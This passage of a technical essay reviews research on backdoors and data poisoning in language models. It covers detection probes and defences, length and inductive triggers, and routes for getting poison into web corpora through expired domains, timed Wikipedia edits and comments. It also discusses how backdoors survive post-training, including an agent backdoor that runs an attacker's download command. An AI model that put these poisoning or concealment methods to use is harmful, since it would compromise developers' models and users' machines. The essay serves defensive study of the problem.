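A probe with a high AUROC can still be impractical. If one input in a million is a trigger and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary input in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every trigger. The probes may also fail on other model families, or on a backdoor whose designer trained it to evade them.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the signals in more detail with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so suppressing them would not always disable the backdoor. The researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them.

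A poisoned model that gets past one of these methods has evaded only that method, and another efficient test might still catch it.

### Is it a backdoor or a feature?

The company can also search the training data, which still contains the poison. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no one can tell a backdoor from a natural feature this way without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. But a photographer who liked cats in hats could have produced similar training pictures innocently. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network classify it as a tennis ball, and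 adding antlers makes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify a picture as a deer.

If an innocent photographer and an attacker could produce exactly the same dataset, no test that examines only the data could distinguish the two cases. This holds even for a test with unlimited computing time, so the argument needs no cryptography. But Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples, not a theorem about which attacks can produce natural-looking data, and a particular attack may still leave obvious signs.

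Every defence therefore has to make an assumption. Spectral methods assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's representations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean images. The voting defence of Levine and Feizi assumes that the features needed for good accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker controls.

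Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training data contain $k$ other examples with that feature, where a higher output means greater confidence in the label. The strength of the feature is how much one further example adds:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

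To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of each dataset. After they removed the 10 per cent of images with the most suspicious scores and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83 per cent for all eight attacks, including the three that the spectral method had largely missed.

One of these attacks, which poisoned 5 per cent of the data, did not fit the assumption at first. When each network trained on half of the data, that half still contained so much poison that adding more poisoned examples changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. The effect appeared when each network trained on only 30 per cent of the data. For this attack, the defence also removed a fifth of the images instead of a tenth.

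A company could not train a large language model 100,000 times, though it might find estimates that take less compute. The assumption is also doubtful for web text, which contains very strong natural features. For instance, a French sentence in a prompt usually changes the language of the reply, and nobody would want to remove that feature.

The company may not need to know who caused a behaviour. If a certain phrase makes a model write flawed code, the company will want to remove that behaviour whether or not an attacker planted it. Such behaviour is hardest to find when it looks harmless in each training example, or when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

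### Input length as a trigger

Some triggers leave no unusual words in the data. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the length of an input can serve as a trigger. Transformers encode each token's position, so information about length is available inside the model. The attacker controls only some of the fine-tuning data, and changes the answers attached to ordinary texts of the right length.

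Wen and colleagues tested backdoors in four open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. The backdoors responded to inputs above a certain length, within a range of lengths or at one exact length. In the main tests, they worked on 97 to 100 per cent of triggers. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91 per cent.

A user can unintentionally set off a backdoor triggered by conversation length, because a conversation grows with every turn. In one experiment, the attacker taught a model to send the conversation to an outside address once it became long. The model did so correctly in 1 per cent of conversations under 500 tokens and 75 per cent of those with at least 700.

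Wen and colleagues tried three published defences:

- **Deleting improbable words.** The backdoor still worked 90.5 per cent of the time at the most aggressive setting. The small decline occurred because deletion made some inputs too short to trigger it.
- **Searching for a suspicious response.** This scanner looks for an output that the model is unusually ready to produce. It did not detect the backdoor.
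- **Mixing the input with other texts.** This method looks for answers that stay the same despite the changes. Each added text was about 60 tokens long, and the backdoor required at least 90 tokens. The method worked when the original input was long enough for the mixture to pass that length reliably, and otherwise showed little difference from a clean model.

The study therefore shows that the backdoor evaded particular tests under particular conditions. Wen and colleagues say it does not show that the backdoor is inherently undetectable. An auditor who suspected that length was the trigger could compare similar inputs of different lengths. The trigger is a minimum length, so about ten comparisons would locate the cutoff among 1,000 possible lengths, with some repetition because the behaviour changes gradually near the cutoff.

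The backdoor also left a trace in the model. In a clean classifier, a probe's ability to separate long inputs from short ones fell to an AUROC of 0.90 in the later layers. In the backdoored classifier, the probe separated them perfectly in every layer. To use this trace, an auditor would have to think of checking length and have a clean model for comparison.

The training data may also contain evidence of the attack. The poisoned inputs look normal, but in the classification experiments many of the answers paired with them are wrong. In the experiments on leaks, the training examples show the model leaking information. A filter that checks only for strange inputs would miss this evidence, but an auditor who also checked the answers might catch it.

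Other attacks split the trigger into parts or use a trigger that isn't text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which the trigger requires one phrase in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and another in the user's message. The training data also teach the model not to respond to either phrase alone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack triggered by fine-tuning the model. An auditor who tests only single strings would miss both attacks.

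### Triggers that do not appear in the data

The training data may not need to contain the trigger. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes "inductive backdoors", including one in a language model fine-tuned to express the goals of a benevolent robot from a film sequel. The same character is a killer in the original film, and the model adopted the killer's goals when told that the current year was the one in which that film is set. The fine-tuning data contained neither that year nor the malicious behaviour. The model had learned the link between them from the film's story during pretraining.

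In another experiment, numerical codes made the model answer as particular US presidents. The data left out two presidents, but in some training runs the model still adopted the right persona when given their codes, because it had learned how the codes matched the order of the presidents.

The training data in the robot experiment contain no triggers or harmful answers, so an auditor who searched for them would find nothing. The auditor could still notice that many examples describe the same character and ask the model about other parts of the story. Betley and colleagues did not prove that their poison escapes every efficient test. The attacker also depends on how the model generalises, which differed between runs on the same data in the presidents experiment.

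Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee that a defender can reconstruct such a backdoor from a sample of the fine-tuning inputs, because the triggers lie outside the distribution of those inputs.

### Traits in apparently unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that data can change a model without containing any text about the change. In *Subliminal Learning*, they gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only numbers in the required format and fine-tuned a student model on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

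They also trained a student on numbers from a teacher that they had made broadly harmful, after removing numbers with well-known sinister associations. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for control models.

The effect generally depends on teacher and student starting from the same base model. A short calculation shows why. Let both start at weights $\theta_0$, let the teacher's later training move it by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the outputs on the inputs used. To leading order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

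$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This is true whether the inputs concern owls, numbers or anything else. The calculation no longer applies if the two models start from different weights, because $\Delta$ then has no particular meaning for the student. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general theorem about a single small step, but it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in a language model.

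Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, and the models could not reliably detect the traits. This again shows only that the data evaded particular tests. An auditor with the same base model could fine-tune it on the suspicious data and question the resulting model. That would reveal a trait the auditor already knew to look for, such as the preference for owls, but finding an unknown trait would take a much wider search.

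The traits were also not backdoors, because they appeared in response to ordinary questions. The need for a shared starting point is a further obstacle for the stranger who publishes web pages, because if the company starts pretraining from new random weights, no earlier model shares them. The danger is greater when a company fine-tunes an existing model on text generated by another model from the same base.

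### What a proof for a poisoner would need

None of these attacks comes with a proof that it escapes every efficient test. Choudhary and colleagues reviewed earlier work in May 2026 and found no data-poisoning attack with such a guarantee. The existing white-box proofs concern attackers who set the weights or choose the random numbers used in training.

Part of the argument about the randomness attacker would also apply to a poisoner. Training is efficient, so if no efficient test could distinguish a batch of poisoned pages $P$ from a batch of honest pages $Q$, none could distinguish the resulting weights, $\mathrm{Train}(D\cup P;\ r)$ and $\mathrm{Train}(D\cup Q;\ r)$.

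It would be difficult to make such poison work. An auditor could split a suspicious batch in half, train a model on one half and measure how well it predicts the other. If the pages taught a rule that applied to further pages of the same kind, the model would predict the second half better than expected. The auditor would immediately detect a password that recurs across the poisoned pages. The test needs a training run but still counts as efficient.

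The backdoor would therefore have to respond to inputs unlike those in the poison, as inductive backdoors do. Its triggers would also have to be infeasible to guess from the data, since anyone who guessed one could try it on the model. The trigger year in the robot experiment does not meet this condition, because anyone who recognised the character could look up the year. The poisoner would need text that looks like ordinary writing but trains the model, through gradient descent, to give a response that only a secret key can activate. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but Kaneko's theorem does not rule it out.

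If the auditor has only the weights, the poisoner can use pages that would look suspicious in the corpus, but a proof would have to show that the trained model conceals the trigger. The attacker in Kalavasis and colleagues' paper can store his password in a form that nobody can feasibly reverse, whereas a poisoner cannot choose how training stores the password. Language models often memorise parts of the poisoned data almost word for word.

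## How outsiders reach web-scale corpora and how much poison is enough

A poisoned page has no effect unless a developer trains on it. An outsider who publishes one does not know whether a crawler will visit it, whether the developer's filters will keep it, or whether later training will undo its effect. Most early poisoning research ignored these questions and assumed that the attacker could change some share of the training data.

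### Expired addresses and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could get chosen content into ten public datasets. Most were large collections of captioned images. The maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

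In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for at most $60 a year. That share is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.01 and 0.61 per cent of each dataset, according to the paper's table (its text gives slightly higher figures). Older lists were more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it came out, expired domains that cost less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1 per cent of its images.

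To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained their own model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or one in 400,000. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted in 60 per cent of cases. The attack caused an error on one particular image and did not plant a backdoor, but it showed that very small shares of poisoned data can matter.

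Wikipedia had a different weakness, because developers train on periodic copies of it instead of the live site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying program visited articles in a fixed order on a public schedule. An attacker could make an edit just before the program reached an article, and editors would correct it too late for that copy. Using records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English articles, and from about 1 to 25 per cent of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

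In response, the maintainers of six of the image lists added a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the image does. The most popular download program can check these hashes, but doing so also rejects many harmless images, because websites constantly resize and re-encode pictures. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 list that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent.

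Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, because pages change all the time for legitimate reasons and nobody keeps a trusted original to compare them with.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who owns none of these pages but can write comments on them. They estimated the probability that an attempted comment reaches the training data as a product of three factors:

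$$P(\text{included})=\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{crawler's text keeps them}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.0013.$$

The first factor comes from about 182,000 pages in a Common Crawl archive from the end of 2025. For the others, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in stored pages with their own text and ran the pages through Dolma 3's published software. Rules about length, repetition and similar features removed most of the pages. Of the remainder, 40 per cent passed the English-language filter, and 47 per cent of those passed the quality filter. When the pages kept their original comments, 7.2 per cent passed all the filters, which is only slightly more, so the poison itself caused few of the removals. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different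 page.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If he tried only pages with comments, he would need about 6,300, based on the same figures. The true numbers could be much higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and many sites have protections against automated comments that don't show up in a stored copy of the page.

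An attacker's access to training data also depends on technical details that have nothing to do with security. For example, advertisers can place their own text on millions of pages, but Graf and colleagues found that adverts do not reach the training data, because the page loads them after the crawler has saved its text. A developer could also keep comments out by removing them before training, but this would discard a lot of useful discussion.

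### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues checked two image collections for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison them. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. The search did not cover text corpora or later years.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the best-known campaign that may have been aimed at language models. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, reported that the network published millions of articles a year on sites that seemed to have few human readers. It suggested that the articles might be meant for the crawlers that collect training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, then tested ten leading chatbots and found they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

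These findings show that someone tried to spread text and that deployed chatbots gave answers containing false claims, but they do not show that the text changed any model's weights. Some of the answers linked to the network's articles, so the chatbots had apparently found them by searching the web while answering. To show an effect of training, someone would have to get the same false claims with web search off and rule out that the model had learned them from other sources. Even then, this would not be a backdoor, because the claims appeared in response to ordinary questions.

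### A constant number instead of a constant share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poison a backdoor needs as models and corpora grow. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

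Souly and colleagues tested a harmless backdoor that was meant to make a model produce nonsense after a trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without any further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in every size of model by the end of training, while text without the trigger stayed coherent.

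The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest, and a model trained on ten trillion tokens would need more than 200,000.

Poisoning is therefore a greater threat if it takes a constant number of documents than if it takes a constant share of the corpus, because a larger corpus then gives an outsider more places to publish without having to write more. The right kind of defence would be a guarantee against a fixed number of documents, such as the vote among separately trained models, but covering 250 added documents would take more than 500 models.

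This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the amount of poison needed does not depend on the amount of clean data. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

In further experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1 and 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more examples to learn the backdoor when many were packed into one batch. They suspect that the model must train on poison in a certain number of separate steps to learn a backdoor. An outsider's pages would usually meet this condition, since 250 documents scattered across a huge corpus would rarely land in the same batch.

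Fine-tuning gave similar results over a wider range. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German in more than 80 per cent of cases from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. With $n$ for the number of training examples and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned ones, Souly and colleagues fitted its success rate with

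$$\text{success}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn against using it to predict results for much larger datasets, because many other formulas would fit the same measurements.

The figure of 250 is specific to this experiment. It depends on document length, the behaviour and the definition of success, and it applies at the end of pretraining, before any post-training.

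### What remains after clean post-training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, gave early evidence that backdoors can survive later training. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code or otherwise misbehave under certain conditions, then applied standard safety training. The backdoors often persisted, especially in the largest models. But the researchers fully controlled the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors, so the study did not show what an outsider could achieve through pretraining data.

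The evidence was mixed on whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a backdoor that made the model output nonsense survived when the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, but that backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on about 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the switch to German almost disappeared. They used German as a stand-in for harmful answers, which real safety training also targets directly. The experiment is weaker evidence about behaviour that the company does not expect and so does not train against.

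Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested such a behaviour in agents that carry out tasks by writing commands for the command line. The backdoor made the agent write a command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Since the attacker could replace that program at any time, one fixed command would give him lasting control over what happened on the user's machine.

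They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or 100 million tokens. All the later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on sample answers, training on preferences between safe and unsafe replies, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

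They compared two triggers. The "rare string" was a sequence of characters that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The "ordinary string" was a company's name inside a file path, which a user at that company could supply without any action by the attacker. Each model received about 1,000 test requests for each trigger and answered each one 32 times. The table shows the results after all post-training, for the more effective of two kinds of poison. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

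| Parameters | Ordinary string: at least one of 32 tries | Ordinary string: single try | Rare string: at least one of 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable if the encounters differ, but repeating the same request may not help much. In the run where the rare string worked best, single tries succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time. If every request had that same chance, 32 tries would produce at least one success on about 73 per cent of requests. The actual figure was 20 per cent, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some requests and hardly ever on others.

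The large gap between the two triggers may not be due to the triggers alone. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the experimenters deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The unrelated tasks are a harder test because the user's request gives the agent no reason to download and run a program.

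Control tests support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never wrote the attacker's command. Poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06 per cent of tries on the unrelated tasks when the rare string was missing, and never on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests. Hu and colleagues did not test the setup requests with the company's name removed from the path, so it is less certain how much the ordinary-string backdoor depends on the name and how much on the kind of request. Standard capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor, since poisoned and clean models scored about the same.

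Clean fine-tuning often made the attack more successful. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try success rate averaged 30 per cent after pretraining and 92 per cent after fine-tuning on sample answers. Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned to respond to requests in the agent's format, so the poisoned behaviour had little opportunity to appear. An auditor who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the danger.

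### Smaller doses

Hu and colleagues tested how little poison is enough by repeating the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string. Each result comes from a single run on the full 100 billion tokens, measured after all post-training.

| Share of the corpus | Tokens | Documents | At least one of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
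| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest dose in the table, the trigger produced the command for about 14 of 1,000 requests, and only in some of the 32 tries. The same requests without the trigger never produced it. This suggests that a trace of the backdoor survived, but the evidence comes from one run, and a dose twenty times as large was slightly less effective.

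Other single runs with different corpora show how unreliable such comparisons are. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, 10 million of them poison, reached 20.8 per cent over 32 tries. The three models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, with ten times as much poison, reached 0.3 to 9.4 per cent.

With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded in any of five runs, at any stage of post-training. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents were much shorter. Theirs averaged 1,680 tokens and those of Hu and colleagues about 200, so 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens in one study and 50,000 in the other. The nearest equivalent to the earlier dose in tokens is 2,500 of the shorter documents. A model trained on that many still wrote the command occasionally, but far less reliably than the earlier models produced nonsense. The two studies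 also differ in behaviour and post-training, so they don't show whether the number of documents needed for an agent backdoor stays constant as corpora grow.

### Why stating the rule worked better than showing it

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. Demonstrations were imitation conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the attacker's command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as manuals or notes on software changes, which stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Declarations worked far better. With the ordinary string and the largest model, they succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of requests, while demonstrations did so on 3.2 per cent. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5 and 0.0 per cent.

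This is surprising because demonstrations look much more like the situation in which the backdoor has to work. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a way of replying from demonstrations, and clean post-training replaces it with another way of replying in similar conversations. The model learns something about the world from a declaration. Post-training trains the agent to use commands but doesn't correct the false rule it was given, so the agent can still use that rule when it decides what to do.

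The model may also have tied the response to the conversation formats used in the demonstrations. An outsider does not know which markers a company will use to separate the user's messages from the assistant's, so the demonstrations used 32 public formats and left out the one used in the finished agent. Declarations have no conversation format, so they avoid this problem. They were also written in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, and the greater variety may have helped the rule carry over to new situations. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

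An attacker can write documents of a kind common in pretraining corpora and rely on the model's ability to act on what it learned in pretraining, so he does not have to guess how a company will train its agent.

### From these experiments to a commercial model

No experiment has followed poison from a live website to a misbehaving product. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, after the point where a developer would have filtered it. Graf and colleagues examined the filters in a simulation, and they poisoned their own models with a set of opinions that had no trigger.

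Filters would probably stop some of this poison, because random tokens look nothing like good prose. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite and improve their data. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned text, the rewriting removed both nonsense and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. Declarations are more like false claims than nonsense, so they might survive too, though the rewriting would also have to preserve the attacker's address exactly.

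Removing duplicates would do little against documents that vary in subject and form. But every document in the agent experiment contained the same unusual address next to an instruction to run whatever it supplies, so a company that searched its corpus for repeated commands might find these documents quickly. Hu and colleagues argue that declarations are harder to filter than demonstrations. That seems right for filters that look for conversation formats, but they did not try to catch either kind. Some poison has fewer features that a filter could search for. Examples are the number sequences that passed on a teacher model's traits and a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a prompt that never appears in the corpus.

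A company can also watch what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, this backdoor has to end in a command that downloads and runs an unknown program, so the company can block such commands or ask the user to confirm them. That would not help against a backdoor whose result looks like ordinary work.

The evidence on whether larger models retain backdoors better is mixed. In the agent experiment they did, with the same corpus and amount of poison. Graf and colleagues found the opposite in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison praised one company over a competitor and made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens. It raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After clean fine-tuning, that preference fell to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 for a clean model. The smallest model kept more of the effect, at 63.9 per cent compared with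 56.5 for its clean counterpart.

The kind of behaviour could explain the difference. An opinion about two companies shows up in ordinary answers, so fine-tuning on ordinary answers can change it. Clean fine-tuning data never include a backdoor's trigger, so they change the backdoor less. The measurements are also rough. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points may be chance, and the agent experiment covered just three sizes. The largest model in any of these studies had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. A corpus of ten trillion tokens is nearly 40 times as large, so the claim that 250 documents would still be enough is an extrapolation.

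All the planted behaviours were simple: producing nonsense, changing language, complying with a request, or repeating one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison can plant commands that adapt to the user's system, or triggers that combine several conditions instead of matching a string. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

Commercial training differs from these experiments in ways that could help either the attacker or the developer. Developers do not publish their filters, and many add a stage with more high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the switch to German, by amounts that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, enough clean data afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.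 A company could therefore gain some protection by training last on the sources it trusts most. An outsider cannot choose when their pages are used in training, but if the pages are spread through the corpus, some will usually come late in pretraining.

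## Whether ordinary pretraining is adversarial in the sense of the proofs

Taken together, the poisoning experiments and the impossibility proofs suggest a short argument:

1. Anyone can add text to the corpora on which developers pretrain language models.
2. A small amount of text can install a backdoor.
3. The backdoor can survive later training.
4. The impossibility proofs show that no efficient test can find a backdoor that an adversary has planted.
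5. Therefore, no efficient test can find the backdoors that outsiders plant in ordinary pretrained models.

If this argument were sound, a company that trained its own model on web text would be no better off than one that bought finished weights from a dishonest contractor.

### Whether the first three premises hold together

Experiments provide evidence for each of the first three premises, but they used very different amounts of poison. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies at the end of pretraining. The best evidence that a backdoor survives all of post-training comes from Hu and colleagues' agents, which were trained on a corpus containing about 500,000 poisoned documents.

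The larger number makes the first premise harder to satisfy. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, someone posting comments on pages that accept them would need about 12.6 million attempts to get that many documents into the corpus. An organisation that publishes millions of articles a year on its own websites might manage this, but a person acting alone probably could not. All three premises may hold for a well-funded attacker who wants to implant a simple behaviour, although no single experiment has tested them together.

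### Two meanings of "adversary"

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument uses "adversary" in two senses. The fourth premise connects with the first three only if its adversary is a hostile person who tries to influence the model. In the proofs, an adversary is anything that has certain powers, such as writing the weights, whatever its intentions. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, for example, the adversary is only a way of writing "for all", and the definition could be stated equally well without one.

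Whether someone is hostile and whether they have the powers assumed in a proof are therefore separate questions. A stranger who publishes poisoned web pages cannot write the model's weights directly, while an honest contractor hired to train the model could write all of them but has no wish to plant a backdoor. A proof that a model's trainer can hide a backdoor in it does not show that someone who controls only the training data can do the same.

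To repair the argument, someone would have to replace the fourth premise with a theorem about attackers who control only part of the training data, and nobody has proved such a theorem.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a hidden backdoor. This practical lesson fits the second sense, and it means that whether the proofs apply to a model depends on who is assessing the risk. A company that pretrains a language model and publishes the weights knows that its own code produced them, so it has to worry mainly about its data and its staff. Someone who downloads the model does not know this. If the publisher were dishonest, it would be a weight-setting attacker, and the proofs about contractors would be relevant to the downloader, whether or not the training data came from the web.

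Even for the downloader, the proofs establish less than the fourth premise claims. The proof for the signature check covers only auditors who query the model, and the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their models too. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the white-box proof of Goldwasser and colleagues applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a paper on modern image classifiers, notes that white-box undetectability for general models remained an open question after that proof. None of these works proves that a contractor can hide a backdoor in an ordinary, unobfuscated language model from an auditor who reads the weights.

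### The weaker conclusion and the best reply to it

The first three premises do support the weaker conclusion that a company cannot infer its model is free of backdoors just because it trained the model itself, with honest code and honest random numbers. An outsider may have planted one, and every published scanner has limits. This is a good reason to search the corpus and restrict what an agent may do, but it leaves open whether a better test of the weights would find the backdoor.

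A defender of the original argument can reply that no one has proved that poisoners cannot achieve white-box undetectability. Kaneko comes closest to a general limit on poisoners, but his theorem concerns only reconstruction. Goldwasser and colleagues thought a poisoner's backdoor would likely be detectable, but they relied on spectral defences that later attacks evaded. People who design secure systems usually assume that an attack is possible until someone rules it out. By that standard, the company should plan as if the original conclusion were true.

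This is a reasonable precaution with little downside, because searching the corpus and limiting an agent's actions are useful whichever way the question turns out. But nobody has proved that poisoners can hide from every efficient test of the weights. If someone did, scanners could catch only attackers who had not used the best method. Without such a proof, a scanner that catches every poisoner with a limited budget remains a sensible research goal.

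Proving that such a scanner exists would also be hard, because the proof would have to give one test that works against every possible set of poisoned pages and separates backdoors from natural features of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the data alone do not determine which features are backdoors.

### Three attackers with different powers

Comparing three attackers shows how much the choice of powers matters. The first is a stranger who publishes web pages. The second supplies a company's entire post-training dataset. The third works at the company and picks both the data and the random seed, the number a program uses to generate all its other random numbers.

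| Result | Stranger | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker who writes the weights or chooses the function can hide a backdoor | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| An attacker who chooses the random numbers can hide a backdoor | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies to certain networks with random layers |
| A defender with enough labelled triggers can reconstruct any rule that labels can install | Applies only if his pages work through labels alone | Applies if the trigger rule affects only labels or preferences | Does not apply if the seed depends on the trigger rule |
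| A vote among separately trained models limits the effect of poison | Applies up to the certified number of documents | No guarantee | No guarantee |

For the stranger, no impossibility proof applies, and the vote gives the company a guarantee if it can afford to train enough models.

The supplier has far more control, because the company has no honest post-training data to counteract his. But no proof shows that he can hide a backdoor either, because he doesn't choose the starting weights or the random numbers. The company also still has the model from before it was trained on his data, and can compare the two versions.

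Much post-training data consists of preferences between two replies rather than labels. Developers often use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A dishonest supplier could prefer the harmful reply whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Kaneko extends his theorem to this case by treating the whole process, from the pairs to the finished language model, as a single training procedure. A defender with as many labelled triggers as the supplier used could construct the same kind of pairs and run the same process. The extra stages between the labels and the model therefore do not make the trigger rule harder to reconstruct in principle, although they add to the defender's computation.

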